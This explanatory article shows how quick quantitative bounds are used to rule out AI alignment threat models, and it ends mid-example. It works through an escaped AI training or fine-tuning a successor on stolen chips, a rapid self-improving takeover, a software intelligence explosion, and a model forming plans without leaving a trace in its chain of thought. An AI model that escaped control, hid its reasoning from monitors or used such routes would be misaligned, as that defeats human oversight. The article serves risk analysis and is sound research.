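# Using Quick Quantitative Bounds to Rule Out AI Alignment Threat Models

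## What a quick bound is and how it dismisses a threat model

A quick bound is a rough calculation meant to show that a quantity cannot be above or below a certain value. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, researchers use quick bounds to decide which dangers deserve attention. A threat model describes a way an AI system could cause harm, in enough detail to identify what that would require. If someone calculates that it would require more computing power, data or luck than could be available, researchers dismiss the threat model. They also use quick bounds to dismiss lines of research.

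Quick bounds are appealing mostly because they save time. A bound takes an hour or an afternoon, while a careful study of a single threat model can occupy a team for months, and there are far more ideas than teams to study them. How sure one should be before skipping the study depends on how much work it would take and how bad a mistake would be.

### Estimates and bounds

Most quick bounds rest on a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation built from a few quantities that are easier to guess than the answer. It is usually accurate to within a factor of ten. The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed at the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and estimated the explosion at 10 kilotons of TNT. The true figure was 20 kilotons, as Muehlhauser recounts in *Fermi Estimates* (2013).

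The usual method is to break the question into factors, estimate a low and a high value for each, and take the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product). Muehlhauser's example is the time an average 15-year-old spends watching television, which is surely between 2 and 400 minutes a day. The ordinary average, 201, is about a hundred times the low value but half the high one. The geometric mean, 28, differs from each by a factor of about 14, so it has a better chance of being within a factor of ten of the true value.

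A quick estimate can still be badly wrong. Muehlhauser also estimated how many new passenger cars Americans buy in a year by multiplying guesses for the monthly sales of a dealership, the dealerships in a town, the towns of 10,000 or more people in a county, and the counties in the country. The result was about a billion cars in a country of 300 million people. Muehlhauser rejected it immediately and started again from the population, which gave 5 million. The actual 2009 figure was 5.5 million.

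The failed attempt shows how a best guess differs from a bound. Multiplying all of Muehlhauser's low values together gives 360,000 cars, and multiplying all the high ones gives 1.8 trillion. The true number is between them, so the bounds held even though the best guess was off by a factor of more than 180. But the upper bound of 1.8 trillion is over 200 new cars a year for every person on Earth. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to exclude anything of interest.

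One of the ranges was also false. Muehlhauser was "pretty sure" that the average county has more than ten towns of 10,000 people. The United States has about 3,100 counties, and ten such towns in each would account for the whole population. The final lower bound was still correct because the other low values, such as a minimum of 300 counties, were low enough to offset the error. A bound is a stronger claim than a best guess, but it can also be wrong.

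### The steps of a dismissal

A dismissal compares two quantities. The requirement is the least of some resource with which the pathway could succeed. The supply is the most of that resource the pathway could have available. The argument then runs as follows:

1. State the threat model, with a deadline if it has one.
2. Name a resource it needs, such as computation, data, reasoning steps or attempts.
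3. Put a low figure on the requirement.
4. Put a high figure on the supply.
5. Divide the requirement by the supply. This ratio is the margin, and the dismissal is only as strong as the margin is large compared with the uncertainty in the two figures.

The low and high figures are also guesses, so the margin has to be large enough to cover any remaining error in them. If the figures were certain, any margin above one would be enough.

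People often skip the third and fourth steps and just compare two best guesses. Suppose the best guess for the requirement is ten times the best guess for the supply, and each guess has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is still about a 12% chance that the supply covers the requirement, and few people would call a catastrophe that likely "ruled out". The guesses must differ by a factor of 100 to bring the chance down to 1%, and by a factor of about 450 to bring it down to 0.1%.

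Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, draws the same distinction between estimating that a value is below a threshold and ruling out that it is above. *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models whose training probably took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that matters in European law. It counts another 22 that the institute believes fall below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers the figure from a model's test scores. When tested on models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by 4.6 for one model, DeepSeek-v2. A best guess of 5×10^24 from such a method therefore does not rule out a true value above 10^25, because the guess would only have to be too low by slightly more than a factor of two.

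### Language models and what it takes to train them

Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model consists of layers of arithmetic that use billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model then runs again on the earlier text plus the new token.

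Developers set a model's weights by training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error. Fine-tuning, which is further training on much less material, then changes how the finished model behaves. Developers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token of text. This counts only the "active" parameters, since many large models use a fraction of their weights for any given token. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that a frontier model of 2026 has about 1.3 trillion active parameters and takes about 1.3×10^27 FLOP to train, which implies about 170 trillion tokens by this rule.

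Current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token feeds into the next forward pass, so a model can carry out a longer calculation than one pass allows. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that the most advanced models relied on such reasoning for hard tasks. People can therefore learn something by reading the chain of thought.

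### A worked example: 1,000 stolen chips

Suppose an AI escapes its developer's control, gets hold of 1,000 high-end chips, and uses them to train a successor from scratch that matches the best models in existence. Part of the worry is that a rogue system might overtake the AI companies after they had chosen to slow down. The estimate needs a deadline, because any number of chips is enough given unlimited time. One year is reasonable, because Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Without a slowdown, a much longer training run would finish well behind.

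The resource is computation. Nvidia's H100, long the standard chip for training, delivers about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, or roughly 40% of its theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The requirement here is 5×10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch's published summary.

Supply in one year: 1,000 × 4×10^14 FLOP/s × 3.15×10^7 s ≈ 1.3×10^25 FLOP

Margin: 5×10^26 ÷ 1.3×10^25 ≈ 40

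The run would take 40 years, which appears to rule out the threat model. Newer figures for the requirement seem to strengthen the case against it. The New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion calculations, just under 10^27, a figure that Parekh (2026) repeats in *AI*. The run would take 80 years at that figure and about 100 at Nesov's estimate.

But these numbers are the amounts of computation companies chose to use, and the argument depends on the minimum that would suffice, which can be lower. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. A more cautious requirement might be 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's training run, though the choice of a tenth is an assumption and somebody could argue for less.

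Epoch AI's totals, however, cover only the final training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies also spend heavily on experiments to find a training recipe that works. An escaped AI would have to pay for its own experiments unless it had taken the recipe with it, in which case it could skip most of them. A low estimate of its costs should therefore leave them out.

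The supply has changed even more. Nesov gives peak speeds, in 4-bit arithmetic, of 5×10^15 FLOP per second for each die of Nvidia's GB200 generation and 17.5×10^15 for each die of its successor, Rubin. Both kinds of chip have two dies, so a Rubin chip at its peak runs almost 90 times as fast as the H100 in the first calculation. No real training run sustains the peak, and developers usually do much of the arithmetic in 8 or 16 bits, which is slower. The peak is still suitable as a high estimate of the supply, which should be generous.

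| Figures used | Requirement (FLOP) | Speed per chip (FLOP/s) | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's run, H100 in ordinary use | 5×10^26 | 4×10^14 | 40 years |
| GPT-6 Astra's run, H100 in ordinary use | 10^27 | 4×10^14 | 80 years |
| GPT-6 Astra's run, GB200 generation at 40% of peak | 10^27 | 4×10^15 | 8 years |
| Cautious requirement, H100 in ordinary use | 10^26 | 4×10^14 | 8 years |
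| Cautious requirement, Rubin at peak | 10^26 | 3.5×10^16 | 33 days |

If the thief has 1,000 H100s, the dismissal keeps a margin of about eight, which is respectable but well below 40. With 1,000 of the newest chips, there is no margin. The margin shrank mainly because of the supply estimate. "High-end chips" vary nearly a hundredfold in speed, and the first calculation used the slow end without saying so.

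The bound on computation no longer rules out the scheme, but the scheme still might not work. The AI would also need trillions of tokens of text, fast connections between the chips, and about three megawatts of electricity that it could use without anyone asking about it. Any of these requirements might support its own bound.

The bound is strongest for the H100s, but it assumes that the AI trains a model from scratch. That is only one route, meaning one way to reach a harmful outcome, which here is an escaped AI in command of a frontier model that serves its purposes. The AI could instead copy an existing model and fine-tune it, which would take far less compute. Suppose the fine-tuning takes 10^22 FLOP, which by the rule of thumb is enough to train a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters on about 1.3 billion tokens. The 1,000 H100s would finish in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours,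 and could repeat the job more than 1,200 times in a year.

The scarce resource on this route is a copy of some frontier model's weights, and computation hardly matters. An AI already running on stolen chips has at least one set of weights, its own. So even the 40-year version of the bound ruled out only one route to the outcome.

### Risks and research directions

The same arithmetic can rule out a research direction by comparing what a method needs in order to work with what researchers could supply. For example, a proposal might require people to read every chain of thought a popular model writes. If the model writes a trillion tokens a day, and one person reading five tokens a second for eight hours gets through 144,000, the proposal needs about seven million readers. This rules out reading everything, but not other ways to reach the same goal, such as reading a random sample or having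 a second model pick out what people should see.

A false dismissal of a risk leaves a pathway to harm unguarded. If the dismissed idea was a research direction, the field goes without a tool it could have had, and the error tends to last because nobody runs the experiment that would have exposed it.

On forums where alignment researchers discuss their working habits, some people say they make an estimate when they catch themselves writing "enormous" or "a lot", or when they wonder whether a plan is feasible. Others express unfamiliar quantities as ratios to familiar ones, such as public spending as a share of national income. Programmers among them remember a figure of a billion operations per second. At that speed, an algorithm whose work grows with the cube of its input can handle about 1,000 items in a second, and one whose work doubles with each added item can handle about 30.

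Such an estimate can also be a reason to keep going. The forum post *Fermi estimating how long an algorithm takes* describes a program that finds prime numbers. Cutting the number of divisions should have made it 100 times faster, but the first attempt made it only 3.5 times faster. The shortfall suggested that something else was slowing the program down, so the programmer, who might otherwise have stopped at 104 milliseconds, rewrote it further and reduced the running time to 9 milliseconds.

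The post also shows how a bound can go wrong. Its estimate for the original program, 200 to 333 milliseconds, is close to the measured 352, but the multiplication behind it is off by a factor of ten. The program makes about 200 million divisions, and the programmer had looked up a figure of 30 to 50 processor cycles for each. On a 3-gigahertz processor, that comes to between 2 and 3.3 seconds, six to nine times longer than the program really took. The figure was typical for a division, and this machine was faster. Anyone who had treated it as a minimum would have wrongly concluded that the program could not finish in under two seconds.

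## Bounds from energy, hardware and computing power

The stolen-chips calculation applied to a single theft of hardware. Some researchers have looked for limits that would hold for any AI, however capable, because they come from physics or the economics of research. Lawmakers in the European Union and some American states also use a computing threshold, reserving their closest scrutiny for models trained with more than a set number of FLOP.

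### Physical limits and the human brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, is the best-known proponent of the idea of a sudden AI takeover. Jacob Cannell, a machine-learning researcher, describes one version in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). In it, a system of roughly human ability rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more efficient, invents nanotechnology (machines that assemble things atom by atom) and kills humanity within days or even hours. Cannell thinks physical limits don't allow a large enough gain in efficiency for this, because the human brain already computes about as efficiently as a conventional computer could.

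The limit comes from heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of it, as Physics World explains:

Minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is 2.9×10^-21 joules per bit. A device running on 10 watts, Cannell's figure for the brain, could therefore erase at most about 3.5×10^21 bits a second. The heat from erasing a single bit is so small that physicists did not measure it until 2012, when they tracked a tiny bead as it moved between two wells in a laser trap (Johnston, *Wiping data will cost you energy*, 2012).

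Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. If so, hardware could go on improving long after AI had matched the brain, and a self-improving AI might race through those gains. Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the gap is more like a factor of ten, which would leave little room for improvement once AI had caught up. His reasoning has four steps:

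1. Computers need reliable bits. Cannell put the cost of a reliable one at about 1 electronvolt (1.6×10^-19 joules), some 50 times Landauer's minimum.
2. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, does more than flip a bit. Cannell treated its work as the multiplication of two 8-bit numbers, which takes about 100,000 charged particles and some 6,000 electronvolts. At 10^14 to 10^15 such operations a second, the brain needs 0.1 to 1 watt.
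3. Signals have to travel. Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses up the energy of one bit to pass the signal on. On this model the brain's wiring needs another 0.1 to 1 watt.
4. The brain runs on about 10 watts, so it is within a factor of ten or so of the minimum for its size.

The first three steps all raise the minimum energy far above Landauer's formula, and critics disputed each of them. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), the forum writer DaemonicSigil pointed out that a computer can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to hold a bit, so reliability need not take 50 times more energy. DaemonicSigil also saw no reason why the multiplication had to be analog. The minimum energy for a digital version is below 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. The argument over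 reliability continued under *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, where one commenter objected that DaemonicSigil had averaged over many erasures, whereas a logic circuit has to erase a particular bit at a particular moment.

The most detailed criticism was about the wires. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, notes in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that moving information has no minimum energy requirement. For example, all the digital data on Earth travels around the Sun every year without using any energy. Wires on a chip lose energy because they carry about 500 millivolts, the voltage that transistors need, although 0.7 millivolts would be enough to send a reliable signal. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so the lower voltage could cut it by a factor of (500 ÷ 0.7)², or roughly 500,000. Byrnes knows of several physically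 possible ways to achieve this saving, but doubts that anyone will manufacture them soon.

Cannell was encouraged that his tile model predicted the energy losses in real chips. Byrnes reached a similar figure with textbook electronics and an ordinary 500-millivolt wire, and regards the match as a coincidence. An estimate can match every existing device and still be no evidence of the minimum possible loss, because those devices may all waste energy in the same way.

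Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, organised a prize for checking them. One entrant calculated the losses in a commercial coaxial cable and found them lower than Cannell's supposed minimum. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel reported becoming much more sceptical and wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid".

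Cannell replied that he had only ever meant conventional computers, the kind people know how to build. That is a reasonable claim about engineering and may well be right for the next few chip generations, but it is much weaker than a claim about thermodynamics. The threat model is about an AI that invents things, and such an AI would still be bound by the laws of thermodynamics but might work out how to make superconducting wires practical.

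Even a correct minimum for synapses would only be a proxy for the energy that thinking requires. It might show that nobody can simulate a brain synapse by synapse on much less than 10 watts, but an AI does not have to simulate a brain, and a better algorithm could reach the same conclusion in fewer steps. Cannell also argues that the brain's software is efficient, but calls these arguments "softer and less quantitative". The physicist David Wolpert, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), thought the brain's heavy energy use was grounds for presuming that evolution had optimised it. He added that scientists know too little about how the brain computes to state the problem precisely yet. A bound on software improvements is the one most needed, because the scenario begins with an AI rewriting its own code.

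Several critics accepted much of the physics but asked why energy per operation should matter. In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, one participant observed that a server drawing 1,000 times the brain's power would still cost less to run than a worker on the minimum wage. Cannell puts the brain's power at 10 watts, so the server would draw 10 kilowatts, which costs about a dollar an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt power station could supply 100,000 such servers.

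Cannell largely agreed, but offered a limit on the number of AIs instead. He put the world's power output at under 5 terawatts, which is about right for electricity. That could run at most 250 million AIs drawing 20 kilowatts each. The upper bound is valid, but 250 million AIs of human ability, thinking around the clock, would be more than enough to worry about. He also accepted that electronics can run about a million times faster than neurons for anyone willing to pay for the power.

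The dismissal failed mainly because the available energy is many times what a brain's worth of computation needs, even by estimates that assume wasteful hardware. Cannell and his critics nevertheless argued at length over how much energy that computation needs. The bound works better against a narrow version of the scenario, in which the AI has to win within hours on the chips that trained it. But it's clear without Landauer's formula that chips don't improve overnight, and the AI could still improve its software in that time. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post pointed out that one loophole is enough.

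### Designing nanotechnology without experiments

Cannell also applies the energy argument to nanotechnology as a weapon. He says living cells copy DNA and rearrange matter using close to the minimum energy, so no nanotechnology will be much more efficient than biology. He concedes that an AI could still kill a great many people with an engineered virus, which would not have to be more efficient than biology.

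Another dispute is over how much computation it would take to design such machines. An AI working in secret might have to get the design right with few or no experiments, so it would have to rely on simulation. In one forum exchange, a researcher who took the danger seriously imagined 10,000 of the best engineers and scientists, with perfect memories and a billion years to think. They could run no interesting experiments and had 10^30 FLOP for simulations. The researcher gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success. A sceptic who runs a nanotechnology company gave them no chance, and objected that 10^30 FLOP would take the largest supercomputer 30,000 years.

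That figure was about right for a machine performing 10^18 operations a second. A million of Nvidia's Rubin chips at their 4-bit peak could perform 10^30 operations in 11 months, though 4-bit arithmetic is far too imprecise for most chemistry. A thousand of the chips would need 900 years. So 10^30 FLOP is out of reach for a fugitive AI but may be within reach for a large company.

More importantly, neither of them estimated the requirement. An estimate is possible for one method, exact quantum simulation. Storing the exact state of 100 two-state particles takes 2^100 numbers, or about 10^30, which rules out exact simulation of anything the size of a useful machine. But chemists have long used approximations whose computing requirements grow far more slowly, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold.

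The sceptic's better argument was that an approximate model of chemistry is useful only if someone can check it, and an AI without a laboratory could check it only against published results, many of which are wrong. AlphaFold lends this some support, since it learned from a large archive of structures that people had measured in laboratories. But this argument rests on a shortage of data that the sceptic did not quantify, so it gives a plausible reason to expect difficulty but does not establish a bound. The other researcher thought the question mattered little, because weaker AIs would make humanity obsolete before any AI could design nanotechnology by thought alone.

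### Computing power as a brake on AI research

If AI systems take over AI research, they could find better algorithms, which would make them better researchers, and so on. This loop is called a software intelligence explosion if it runs on existing chips. It is a threat model because society might have only months to respond. The usual objection is that research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing power, or compute, so even a million brilliant researchers would be limited by the machines available.

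Economists have a standard way to express this, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute and L is research labour, human or artificial. The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters at present. The exponent ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and as ρ falls, each becomes harder to replace.

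The maximum speed follows in a few lines. Measure K and L in units of their present amounts, so that K = L = 1 and Y = 1 today. Hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and its term vanishes, which leaves

Maximum Y = α^(1/ρ)

Tom Davidson works through this formula with α = 0.5 in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table adds a second column with α = 0.67, which is what Epoch AI's Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate compute's weight to be.

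| ρ | Maximum speed-up, α = 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 7.4 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 55 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

The maximum is very sensitive to ρ, rising from about 6 at ρ = −0.4 to about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1. The choice of α matters nearly as much when ρ is near zero.

To dismiss the threat model on this basis, we need to know how fast an explosion would have to be. Davidson defines one as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware. "Effective" means that doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use a rate at which training becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, the 100,000-fold gain takes ten and a half years, so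 research would have to run more than ten times faster than today to achieve it in one. This is a low estimate of the required speed-up because it ignores the likelihood that ideas get harder to find.

The maximum falls short of this requirement only if ρ is below about −0.3 with α at 0.5, or below −0.17 with α at 0.67. Davidson had heard that economists' estimates for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, so most of that range rules out an explosion, but the margins are thin. At −0.4, the figure Epoch AI had borrowed from a study of American manufacturing, the required research speed is less than twice the maximum. Even at −1.2, it is only about six times the maximum.

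Davidson thinks ρ is closer to zero in AI research than in a factory, for several reasons. The estimates of ρ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure only the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI systems doing research might also become smarter and faster. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

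A sceptic might reply to the last point that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest training runs, and better algorithms don't make more of those possible. Davidson answers that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet progress did not slow down. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, the forum version of the piece, argued similarly that the ratio of raw compute to labour has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less so against one based on large experiments.

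He rejects values of ρ below −0.3 partly because they imply that unlimited superhuman researchers could not speed up progress tenfold, which he finds implausible after talking to people in the field. This argument is more open to challenge because it comes close to assuming what is in dispute, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed-up. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, and he gives a 10 to 40% chance of an explosion despite the limits on compute.

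In that range, the constraint has little effect until labour has increased greatly. With α at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour speeds up research 6 times if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times if ρ is 0. A 100,000-fold increase speeds it up 20 times if ρ is −0.2 and 316 times if ρ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the exponent directly. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies buy far more compute per employee when it gets cheaper, the two inputs are easy to substitute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which converts to the exponent by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

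Their first model gave σ = 2.58, or ρ of about 0.6, which implies no maximum speed-up. Their second model used the same data but replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. It gave σ = −0.10, which the theory doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers add nothing without more experiments, so the maximum speed-up is 1.

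The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had one report on how OpenAI divided its 2024 spending, and from it they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". Neither estimate is good enough to dismiss the threat model or to confirm it.

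Ho and Whitfill argue that even with ρ at exactly 0, where there is no maximum, the loop may fizzle out. The outcome then depends on the return to research, r, defined so that doubling research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If AI labour could do all the work, progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI. But if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed, only a third of the effort grows, and r effectively falls by a factor of three, which puts all the estimates below 1. Davidson, also assuming ρ = 0, had concluded that returns were "comfortably good enough" for an explosion.

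Because of such conflicts, Ho and Whitfill want experiments. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to its researchers and measure how much each group discovers, or test whether algorithms found in small training runs also work in large ones. Some evidence suggests they often don't. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats the evidence for this kind of bottleneck as shaky. A proper test needs as much compute as a frontier training run.

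Experiments run now may not settle the matter either. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* points out that present-day AI probably cannot do all of AI research, so its returns would diminish even if a more complete system's would not. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar view. Experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and each camp can interpret new data to fit its own.

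Google DeepMind's experience shows how this can happen. In October 2026 the company said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). Its internal capabilities index had risen steadily, and it attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026).

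The October statement is what we would expect if compute were the bottleneck, since code had become easy to produce but progress had not accelerated. But humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, so human labour could equally have been the bottleneck. The November statement gives no figure for the speed-up. DeepMind's compute was also growing, so neither statement shows what a very large number of AI researchers would achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

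The formula also omits constraints that could slow an explosion even if ρ were favourable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the compute used for experiments from the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that trains new models, any of which could run short first. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a project can use only as many agents at once as it can coordinate. In the other direction, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, describe three feedback loops by which AI could build better AI. Only one of them is software, so a limit that holds hardware fixed does not cover an AI that designs better chips.

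For now, the compute argument is a reason to think a software intelligence explosion is less likely, but it is too weak to rule one out. The 2026 review of AI research automation calls the evidence on compute mixed. It finds that productivity gains have not reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Training compute as a legal threshold

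The European Union's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. These thresholds rest on the presumption that making a model dangerous takes a great deal of compute, so models below them need less scrutiny.

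The threshold is in effect an estimate of the requirement, and a model's training compute is the supply. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is a factor of ten below the EU threshold. Training compute is a useful measure because developers can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in mid-2024 would take only about 6×10^23 by the end of 2026. That would more than cancel the margin of ten, making the smaller model the more capable one. This matters for any fixed danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, but less for the AI Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones available. Nesov estimates that those now take more than 100 times the EU threshold to train.

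Longer reasoning at run time also weakens the presumption, because it adds compute that the thresholds don't count. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition with one attempt at each, and 83% when it made 64 attempts and took the most common answer. The weights and training compute were the same in both cases. In Epoch AI's *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that developers could cut training compute by about a factor of ten by using 10 to 100 times more compute on each use. By that estimate, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute can perform like one at the threshold for anyone who pays for the extra reasoning.

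Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters that generates a trillion tokens a day therefore uses about 2×10^23 FLOP daily. At that rate, it uses as much compute in about 50 days as a 10^25 FLOP training run.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the problem worse. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described fine-tuning an existing model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, prepared largely with its much bigger R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in the same competition, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its original training, on up to 18 trillion tokens, had taken about 3.5×10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, and the 800,000 examples added very little, so its total stayed at about a third of the EU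 threshold. That total leaves out the compute used to train R1, which accounts for most of the compute behind the smaller model's skill at these problems.

Performance on mathematics problems is a poor guide to danger, but distillation can transfer other skills too. Lawmakers partly anticipated this. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, but does not mention the computation used to train the model that generated it. California's law counts computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation on the scale of DeepSeek's example would cost far less.

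The AI Act also lets the European Commission correct mistakes by designating a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its test results and number of users, or by changing the threshold itself. This makes 10^25 FLOP a sensible way to decide which models to examine first. It doesn't prove that smaller models are harmless, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling and the threshold leaves out much of the compute a model uses.

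## Bounds on how much a model can reason without writing it down

Many safety researchers count on spotting harmful plans in a model's chain of thought. They worry that a model could form a plan entirely in its internal computation and leave no trace of it in its writing. The quick bound against this threat model is that one forward pass is too short for a long chain of reasoning, so a model with a complicated plan has to write some of it down.

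A model's unwritten reasoning is limited by the number of serial steps it can perform, meaning steps that cannot begin until the previous one has finished. The supply is the largest number of serial steps the model can perform between one piece of readable text and the next. The requirement is the smallest number it would need to form a dangerous plan.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer of a Transformer works on the output of the layer below. It can also use earlier tokens through an operation called attention, but only what the lower layers computed for them. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text, and returns to the first layer only when the model produces a token and reads it on the next forward pass. Any chain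 of reasoning that needs more steps than one pass allows has to go through the tokens.

The argument limits how many operations a model can do one after another, but not how many it can do in parallel. A model with 1.3 trillion active parameters performs about 2.6 trillion operations for each token, and it can do nearly all of them in parallel.

### Counting serial steps

The number of layers is an imprecise measure of how much a model can reason without writing it down, because it's unclear what should count as a layer and some layers do more than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a more exact measure, circuit depth, from complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems require. The paper treats a network as a circuit of gates, each of which performs one simple operation on at most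 two numbers. Circuit depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

A computation's depth can be much smaller than its number of operations. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, and doing them one after another gives a depth of 999. But a circuit can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 10 rounds. Adding n numbers this way has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

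Many different circuits can compute the same function, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth by the shallowest:

Depth of a network = the smallest depth of any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function

"Reasonable size" means that the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of parameters. Without this condition, a giant lookup table with the answer to every possible input would make almost any calculation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth. An upper bound is what we need to dismiss a threat model, because our estimate of how much the model can reason without writing it down should err on the high side.

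The worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden neurons then apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

1. In the first hidden layer, every neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies ReLU (1 step), for a depth of 2.
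2. In the second, every neuron performs four multiplications at once (1), adds four products in pairs (2) and applies ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
3. The output performs four multiplications at once (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

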